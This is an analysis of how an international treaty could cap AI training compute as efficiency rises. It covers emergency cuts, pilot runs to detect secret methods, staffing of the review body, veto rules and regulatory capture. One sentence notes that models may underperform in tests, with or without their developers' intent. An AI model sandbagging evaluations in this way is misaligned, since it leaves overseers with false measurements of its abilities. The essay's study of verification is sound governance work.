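In September 2026 the start-up Magic announced a bigger saving. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic's methods match the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic measured how well each model predicted private code, recent research papers and worked maths solutions, and the saving ranged from 45-fold to 127-fold. Magic then trained a model with roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, about the level of MIRI's proposed cap, and this model beat every open base model Magic tested.

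Magic attributes the gain to tens of separate changes. Twenty-two independent improvements, each multiplying efficiency by 1.2, would be enough to produce it. The company kept the changes private, so outsiders saw years of small steps as one jump.

Anthropic's efficiency also surprised outsiders. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, some far less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026) adds that Anthropic did not disclose how much each new method had contributed. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news really bad for treaties that depend on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that the strongest models could still have used more, since McCandlish had said only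 "most".

McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. The evidence for this is hard to assess. METR, which evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

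The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Capability growth roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024, before coding agents were much use, and at Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. None of this evidence shows that AI-run research makes tenfold jumps more frequent. Amodei wrote in 2025 that companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and rarely 10 times. Faster research would probably bring both small and large gains sooner, so it is sensible to plan for more large ones.

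### One shock under each design

Suppose the cap starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and efficiency triples every year. At the end of month six, all developers get a method that makes training another ten times more efficient. Scheduled cuts are spread evenly over the year, and all measurements are accurate. The annual review takes five months to change the cap, about as long as the EU's procedure. The target is to keep effective compute at its starting level, and the table shows the effective compute allowed as a multiple of that level.

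| Design | Just after the gain | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap never changes | 17 | 30 | 90 | 270 |
| Cap divided by 3 each year | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cap divided by 10 each year | 5.5 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Annual review, no schedule | 17 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Division by 3, plus one-way expert cuts decided within a month of each annual review | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Division by 3, plus a quarterly formula that removes any excess above twice the target | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
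| Division by 3, plus an emergency cut within days, later confirmed | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same emergency cut, lapsing after 30 days | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The threefold schedule never fully offsets the efficiency gain. The tenfold schedule does so about 1.9 years after the treaty starts, or 17 months after the gain. But it limits developers to 55% of the target just before the gain, and to 8% by the end of year four.

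The annual review corrects most of the error, but only in month 17, and by then the cap is 47 times too loose. Governments that followed the Montreal Protocol's procedure would need at least 14 months to adjust a schedule, so their cut would come in month 20 at the earliest. The emergency cut is by far the fastest, if somebody detects the gain and the governments confirm the cut.

### Detection, decision and compliance

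The delay before a cut takes effect is the time needed to detect the gain, decide on the cut and make developers comply. An emergency power shortens only the decision. If detection took eleven months, as Epoch AI's estimate did, an emergency cut would also arrive in month 17. The annual review would then miss the gain in month 12 and correct for it only in month 29.

Compliance depends on the size of the cap. By month six, the threefold schedule has lowered the cap to 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which 10,000 H100 chips could reach in about 16 hours, based on MIRI's figures. A site with that many chips could complete over 40 such runs in a month. Few runs would be under way at any moment, but every week of delay would let many new ones start and finish.

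A run that used all of Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP cap would take almost four months on 100,000 H100s, so suddenly lowering the cap could interrupt very expensive work. Inspectors could pause a run before it passed the new limit and let the developer resume if the alarm proved false. Waiting until the run finished would be riskier because, as Barnett points out, developers save many copies of a model during training and nobody knows how to verify that they have deleted them all.

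### Gains that one developer keeps secret

A developer with a secret method could test it in small experiments and then use it in one training run at the cap. Inspectors who tested only finished models would discover the method too late.

The treaty could require developers to train a pilot model before a large run, using the same methods and a tenth of the compute. Inspectors would compare it with a reference model trained with the same amount of compute as the pilot. Magic already does something similar. It trains models at 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP and fits a curve through the results. A pilot would add about 10% to the cost and should reveal a tenfold efficiency gain before the full run began.

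The pilot can't be much smaller. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't help large ones, while other gains, like the transformer's, grow with the size of the run. Inspectors would also need to check that the developer had not submitted a deliberately poor pilot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for a wide range of claims, and Barnett suggests resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants.

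Pilots would miss gains that come after pre-training. The first round of reinforcement learning for R1 took about six times the compute that MIRI's draft would let anyone add to an existing model, so that limit would have slowed reasoning training at first. Distilling R1's reasoning into another model takes far less compute. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of training data are enough. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below any limit in the draft. One such model scored 94% on a maths test, against 97% for R1. Inspectors would therefore need to retest existing models as well as approve new runs.

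### Emergency powers in other laws

Regulators in other fields can already act first and confirm the decision later. Under the US Controlled Substances Act, the Attorney General can temporarily place a new drug in the most restricted category. British ministers can ban a new drug for up to a year under the Misuse of Drugs Act. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act allows emergency workplace rules.

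| Power | Trigger | Takes effect | Lasts | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US temporary drug ban | Imminent hazard to public safety | After at least 30 days' notice | Two years, plus one if permanent proceedings are pending | The ordinary scheduling procedure |
| British temporary drug ban | Misuse, actual or likely, that can cause harm | At once | Up to one year | Both Houses of Parliament, within 40 sitting days |
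| US emergency workplace rule | Grave danger to workers | On publication | Six months | A permanent rule |
| MIRI's draft | Security risk from inaction | At once | 30 days | Council approval, with US and Chinese vetoes |

In August 2016 the US Drug Enforcement Administration gave notice of a temporary ban on the active ingredients of kratom, a plant people use as a stimulant and painkiller. It withdrew the plan that October after a public outcry. The notice helped opponents challenge a doubtful decision, but 30 days' notice of a compute cut would give developers time for dozens of training runs before the lower cap took effect.

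Temporary measures can last much longer than planned. The US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a group in February 2018, and Congress repeatedly extended the ban before making it permanent in July 2025. Vague triggers are also easier to dispute than a measured efficiency gain would be. In November 2021 the US government required vaccination or testing at large employers under an emergency workplace safety power that applies only when workers face "grave danger", and the Supreme Court blocked the rule two months later.

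The British procedure looks most like MIRI's, but a government with a parliamentary majority can usually win the confirming vote, whereas two rival governments with vetoes may not agree within 30 days. An emergency cut to a compute cap should instead last perhaps 90 days and become permanent if a second team confirms the gain. It should end at once if the team finds no gain, but stay in force if the team can't finish because a developer or government refuses access.

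### False alarms and missed ones

Acting on a false alarm makes the cap too strict, and missing a real gain leaves it too loose. With *S* and *L* again standing for the harm from these two errors, and *p* for the probability that the gain is real, cutting does less expected harm than waiting when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *L*)

If a missed gain is nine times worse than a false alarm, a probability of just over 10% is enough.

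Suppose one check in ten coincides with a real jump, and the check catches 90% of real jumps but has the 38% false-alarm rate that Ho and colleagues found in their simulations. Only 21% of alarms would then be real. If a second, independent test also caught 90% of real jumps but gave false alarms only 5% of the time, the probability of a real jump after two positive results would be 83%.

The response could grow with the evidence. After one positive result, inspectors could spend two weeks approving no new runs above a tenth of the cap. This costs developers little, since they can run the same training later. A second positive result would trigger the 90-day cut. The evidence for that cut should include:

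- a model whose training FLOP inspectors have measured themselves;
- results on unpublished questions and text which show that the cap now allows at least three times the target;
- tests with equal computation per answer, and again with as much as users would realistically pay for.

The last condition matters because Epoch AI attributes about half of the reasoning gain in Claude models to longer thinking. With equal computation per answer, a tenfold gain of this kind would look like only a threefold one. But a lower running cost alone should not trigger a cut in the cap. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports a system that its developers say costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model, but that figure does not measure the compute needed to train it.

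The trigger should also compare the cap with the target, not with the usual pace of progress. A tenfold gain equals about two years of progress if efficiency triples each year, but less than seven months at the top of MIRI's range, 60 times a year. Experts could therefore argue for a long time over whether such a gain was a jump, as they did over V3. Meanwhile, the cap would be ten times too loose whether or not it was.

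### Would a lower starting cap be enough?

A sufficiently low starting cap might make emergency powers unnecessary. If training a dangerous model took 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods available at the start, a cap of 10²⁴ would leave a hundredfold margin. After a tenfold efficiency gain, the cap would still be ten times too low to train one. The expert body would have time for an ordinary review, and it would do less harm if it missed a warning.

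However, nobody knows where the danger begins, and a gain like Magic's would reduce the same margin to a factor of two. McCandlish's disclosure also suggests that a low cap is closer to today's best models than outsiders thought. If a frontier model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftyfold gain would let a developer match it with 10²⁴ FLOP. A low cap also wouldn't reliably prevent such gains, since many of the innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* took very little compute to develop.

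Starting at 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁴ would add another factor of ten to the margin, but developers would be held to a cap ten times lower from the first day, whether or not a jump ever came. With threefold annual cuts, the cap would also take about two years instead of four to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins. A moderately low cap with an emergency power to lower it would restrict developers less, because they would face the extra cut only when inspectors had evidence of a gain.

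## Who would sit on the review body, who would control it, and how it could be captured

An emergency cut to the cap depends on people who can tell whether a reported efficiency gain is real. Few people can, and many of them work for the companies that a cap would restrict or, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, own shares in them. Experts without such ties usually lack the data. Most outside evaluators get no more access to a model than an ordinary user, and the figures needed to settle a dispute about training efficiency are trade secrets or, in government laboratories, state secrets.

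### Where the experts could come from

A government can hire some of these people for far less than companies pay, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff of about 100 from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join. According to the institute, its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ.

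The EU's AI Office has had more trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 and had not yet found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. By June 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

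A review body could draw on four groups:

| | Knowledge | Independence | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | Strong on published methods, weak on secret ones | Good, unless companies fund their research | Fees on top of a salary |
| Seconded government staff | Uneven, though some see intelligence reports | They return to a government that may want a particular cap | Their home government pays |
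| Former laboratory employees | Best on the day they leave | They may keep shares or hope to go back | A large cut |
| Permanent inspectors | Grows with years on site | They don't need a job in industry, but may come to sympathise with people they see daily | Government scale for a whole career |

Former AI lab employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly. If efficiency triples every year, someone who left two years ago knows methods that are a ninth as efficient as the current ones. Some good candidates will also refuse to sell their shares in AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a prospective $900 billion in May 2026, so a $100,000 holding would have grown to $22.5 million, ignoring dilution. Letting members keep their shares and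 sit out decisions about the companies they hold shares in wouldn't help, because a cap affects every company.

A mixed body would probably work best. Permanent inspectors could run the experiments and test developers' models, since that work needs continuity and full access. A part-time panel of academics and former AI lab employees who own no shares in AI developers could interpret the results. Governments will want their own staff present to confirm that nobody is cheating, but those staff don't need a vote on the estimate.

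### Appointment, money and publication

Governments can influence an expert body through their choice of its leaders, without telling it what to conclude. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run its AI testing centre, then changed its mind within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had found out about Burns's time at Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a department official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of experience that was a qualification for it. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months.

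In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The reference experiments described earlier would cost about $1.5 million, or 15% of the American budget and 2% of the British one.

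Neither body had a secure legal basis when it started. A minister's decision created the British institute, and its mandate changed twice in 15 months (*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026). In June 2026 a US House committee advanced a bill to put the American centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A treaty could establish its review body in the text from the start, but that alone wouldn't protect the body's staff or budget.

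In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can dismiss them. It also adopts the budget, which its members fund. Because these decisions need consensus, neither the United States nor China could dismiss a Director-General alone, but either could leave the post empty by rejecting every candidate or leave the body without money by rejecting every budget. To prevent this, the old Director-General could stay until a successor arrived, and last year's budget could continue, adjusted for inflation. A single longer term would also remove the incentive to please both governments to win reappointment, though a poor director might then stay for years.

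Access to data matters just as much. The British institute can't compel a company to disclose anything, and its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which AI companies largely decide what evaluators test, who tests and what the public learns. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their laboratories with privileges like those of employees, but disputes over publishing the findings soon followed.

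A treaty should give its experts a right to the data and set a date for publishing their estimate that no government can delay. Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding. Under a compute cap, that finding should lead to a stricter limit, just as missing data would under a formula modelled on the one for whaling.

### Advice or decision

Governments can ignore an advisory body, as the European Commission is free to do with its scientific panel's advice on the compute threshold. But advice can still have influence if it is public. The British institute had no power to block a release, yet security experts widely cited its tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, which it published six days after the company announced the model. An advisory body that isn't allowed to publish has much less influence.

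A review body that sets the cap itself can act faster than one that only advises, and it doesn't need a new agreement for each cut. But there is also more reason to capture it, and governments will fight harder over who sits on it. A treaty can instead have governments choose the target and the percentile while the experts estimate efficiency. The cap is then calculated from those inputs, and governments vote only if they want to depart from it.

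The voting rule determines how easily they can. In a 2002 book, the political scientist George Tsebelis used "veto player" to mean anyone whose agreement is needed to change a policy. Policies become harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their aims move further apart. Adding a veto player whose aims lie between those of the existing ones makes no difference.

Suppose seven governments have signed a treaty. A and B are rivals with large AI industries, and the other five are smaller states. They would prefer these caps:

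- C: 5 × 10²² FLOP
- D and E: 10²³
- B and F: 2 × 10²³
- G: 5 × 10²³
- A: 10²⁴

Each government supports whichever option is closer to its preference on a logarithmic scale. In one case the cap is 10²⁴ and the experts propose cutting it to 10²³, which every government except A and G supports. In another the cap is 10²³ and the experts propose raising it to 10²⁴, which only A and G support. The table lists the decisive government, the least willing one whose support the proposal needs. In the last row, the decisive government is the one least willing to reject the proposal.

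| Rule | Default outcome | Cut to 10²³ | Rise to 10²⁴ | Range in which the cap is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all seven | Old cap | Fails; A decisive | Fails; C decisive | 5 × 10²² to 10²⁴ |
| Two-thirds (five votes) | Old cap | Passes; B and F decisive | Fails; D and E decisive | 10²³ to 2 × 10²³ |
| Two-thirds, plus a majority of the rivals and a majority of the smaller states | Old cap | Fails; A decisive | Fails; D and E decisive | 10²³ to 10²⁴ |
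| Veto for each rival | Old cap | Fails; A decisive | Fails; B decisive | 2 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ |
| Experts' proposal stands unless all reject it | Experts' cap | Passes; C decisive | Passes; A decisive | None |

Requiring consensus makes a cut no harder to pass than giving each rival a veto, because A is the main obstacle under both rules. The smaller states' vetoes matter only for raising the cap, where C is stricter than B.

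Under the double majority, A can block the cut as long as A and B are the only AI powers in the group. If F joins the group, B and F outvote A and the cut passes. If G joins instead, A and G block it. So a dispute over which countries count as AI powers could decide the cap for years.

The table treats the effect of a cap as constant. If efficiency triples each year and governments care about effective compute, an unchanged cap of 10²⁴ FLOP becomes too loose even for A. After about 2.1 years it allows ten times what A wants, and A would accept a cut in effective compute to the experts' original target of 10²³. Deadlock might therefore end by itself, but by then the cap allows a hundred times more effective compute than the experts advised. A could also hold out for a smaller cut if the rules let it make a counter-proposal. If a default schedule exactly offset the efficiency gains, A would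 never have this reason to compromise, but the cap would also never allow more than A's preferred limit.

If the experts' proposal stands unless every government rejects it, the treaty avoids deadlock, but a captured body could then loosen the cap with the support of A alone. The treaty could apply that rule only to cuts and require two-thirds of governments, including both rivals, to approve a rise. In the example, the cut would pass and the rise would fail. A may refuse to sign such a treaty, so the drafters might have to limit the size of each cut.

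Governments that lose their veto over a body's decisions may use their power over appointments instead. The World Trade Organization adopts rulings in trade disputes unless all its members object. The United States was unhappy with the rulings of the organization's Appellate Body and blocked new appointments to it. In December 2019, the body was left with too few members to hear appeals.

### What counts as capture

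The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. A few firms with much at stake can organise more easily than a large public whose members each have little at stake. On this view, a leading AI developer might welcome a strict cap that held back its rivals.

Later writers thought people diagnosed capture too easily. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on preventing it, asked for evidence that an industry's own efforts had repeatedly turned regulation away from the public interest. A decision that pleases an industry isn't enough to show capture. Capture can also happen without bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it often grows out of ordinary contact between regulators and companies, especially in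 complex technical fields. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that capture is more likely when innovation is fast, resources are concentrated and the industry knows more than its regulator, all of which are true of AI development.

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled regulatory capture more precisely in 1991. In their model, an agency knows something about a firm's costs that the legislature doesn't. A firm with low costs profits if the agency conceals this, because the legislature then sets generous terms. Similarly, a developer with efficient training methods benefits if the reviewers fail to report how good those methods are, because the cap stays higher. Laffont and Tirole's remedy is to make the firm's terms depend less on the agency's report. For a compute cap, that favours limiting how much a single estimate can change the cap.

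A treaty could also include a check for capture that compares the body's old estimates with better measurements made later. An honest body should err in both directions. If it was equally likely to estimate too high or too low, and the errors were independent, eight underestimates in a row would have a 1 in 256 chance. Such a run would justify replacing the method and examining who chose it, though it wouldn't prove capture, because a bad method can also cause a lasting bias.

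### Shaping the evidence

Developers can influence the estimate through the choice of tests. For example, the measured gain from reasoning training is about 10-fold if all the tests cover maths and science. If half of them cover creative writing and show no gain, the average on a logarithmic scale falls to 3.2-fold. A developer could defend the wider set of tests as more representative, and the cap would end up about three times looser. The treaty should therefore name the dangerous skills that matter before anyone knows which tests favour which developers.

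Developers can also choose which results to reveal. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, before it released Llama 4. A company that tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the best score gains about two standard deviations from luck alone. Under a cap, a developer would instead submit the variant that looked least efficient. If measurement error typically amounts to a factor of two, the worst of 27 would make training look about four times less efficient than it is. Inspectors can prevent this by choosing the variant themselves and recording every test. Models may also underperform in tests, whether or not their developers intend it.

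The same paper compares evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue with the credit-rating agencies that bond issuers paid before the 2008 financial crisis. A treaty could avoid this dependence by charging a fee for each advanced chip and giving the money to the review body under a fixed formula. A fee for each approved training run would be worse because the body would earn more by approving more runs.

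A review body that changed its source of money could still be influenced by its new funders' interests. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on international monitoring of AI, warns that government-linked foundations could compromise a monitoring body, and that philanthropists who fund AI safety have their own assumptions about the risks. Most of these philanthropists are in the United States, so an international body that relied on them might seem like an American project to other countries.

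Governments may want a cap that binds their rivals more than themselves. Suppose country A's developers get twice as much capability from each FLOP as country B's. A would prefer the same FLOP cap for everyone, because its developers could then train models with twice the effective compute. B would prefer a cap on each developer's effective compute, which would halve A's FLOP allowance relative to B's. Each government could call its preferred rule fairer, and the experts would have no scientific way to choose between them. A state that already had the strongest models might also support a very low cap to preserve its lead.

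The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why companies and governments could abuse judgement-based rules more easily than uniform numerical limits. If a compute limit applies to every company, a government can't use it to punish one it dislikes. A company could still bribe officials to overlook a violation, but investigators can check a compute count more easily than they can prove an assessor's judgement was biased.

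Expert review of a common cap avoids part of this problem, because the limit the experts choose applies to everyone. They could still favour or punish individual companies by granting exemptions or pausing particular training runs. Those decisions need written criteria and a right of appeal more than the cap itself does.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Developers will share more data if inspectors can use it without copying it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes confidential computing, in which a developer supplies a model, an evaluator supplies the tests, and each learns only the final result. Both can inspect the program that runs the tests. The system may not withstand an attack by a capable state, so the board also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. But sealing the data makes mistakes harder to find. An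 expert who sees only a score can't tell whether the model was trained on the questions, so a few inspectors would still need full access under strict secrecy rules.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods, during which people may not move between a company and the body that audits it. A two-year wait before joining the body removes some of a recruit's loyalty to the company but leaves their knowledge out of date. Requiring the same wait after they leave stops experts from trying to please a future employer, but few will accept two years without work in their field. Paying one expert the British institute's top salary for those two years would cost £290,000. The rule on leaving deserves priority, because the body can reduce recruits' conflicts of interest by requiring them to sell their shares.

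Rotating inspectors between developers keeps friendships from affecting their judgement. But an inspector who moves every two years and needs six months to understand each developer's methods would spend a quarter of their time learning. Moving one member of each team at a time would keep some of that knowledge on the team. Inspectors who move would still take what they know to a competitor's site, so rotation also needs strong secrecy rules.

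Published dissents let outsiders see when a majority has overruled good evidence. They also give any government that dislikes a cut a ready argument against it, and a signed dissent may expose its author to pressure at home. The body could publish the dissenters' reasons and number immediately, and their names some years later. This would protect experts during the dispute, but outsiders would take longer to discover that an expert always voted with one government.

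Rival estimates offer stronger protection. Three teams could each estimate efficiency, and the treaty could use the middle figure, so anyone trying to move the cap would have to influence at least two of them. If each team independently had a 20% chance of being captured, the chance of at least two being captured would be about 10%. Running the reference experiments three times would cost a still modest $4.5 million or so. Finding three sets of qualified people would be harder, and teams that relied on the same developers for data would share blind spots. California may help supply such teams. Kalkar and colleagues describe a law passed in September 2026 under which the state will officially recognise independent AI evaluators that show expertise, independence and documented methods.

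Employees may know about a hidden method long before inspectors do. Barnett and the UN Scientific Advisory Board both recommend legal protection for whistleblowers. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and investigating them takes inspectors away from other work. An employee in a country that jails people for passing secrets to foreigners is unlikely to trust a treaty's promise of protection, so more violations would come to light in open countries than in closed ones. Relocating the employee's family would help, but a government that wanted to hide a violation would probably refuse to allow it.

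### Capturing a schedule

A fixed schedule gives developers fewer occasions for lobbying, but they can capture it when negotiators choose the rate. Suppose the best evidence supports dividing the cap by 3 each year, and developers persuade the negotiators to use 2.5. After ten years, the cap would be 6.2 times as high as the evidence supports, without further lobbying. Under annual review, developers would have to win a 20% concession ten years in a row to gain as much.

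Developers also have their greatest information advantage at the start, before inspectors have measured anything. But a treaty negotiation draws attention from journalists and voters who would not follow a yearly technical meeting. In Stigler's terms, the public can organise more easily for one large decision than for many small ones. This is an advantage of a schedule, although it depends on the negotiators publishing the evidence for the rate they chose.

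They could also start with a strict provisional rate and replace it after a year with a permanent one calculated from the inspectors' first measurements. But developers would know that one year's results would set the rate for the next decade, and would have a strong reason to hide their best methods until the year was over.
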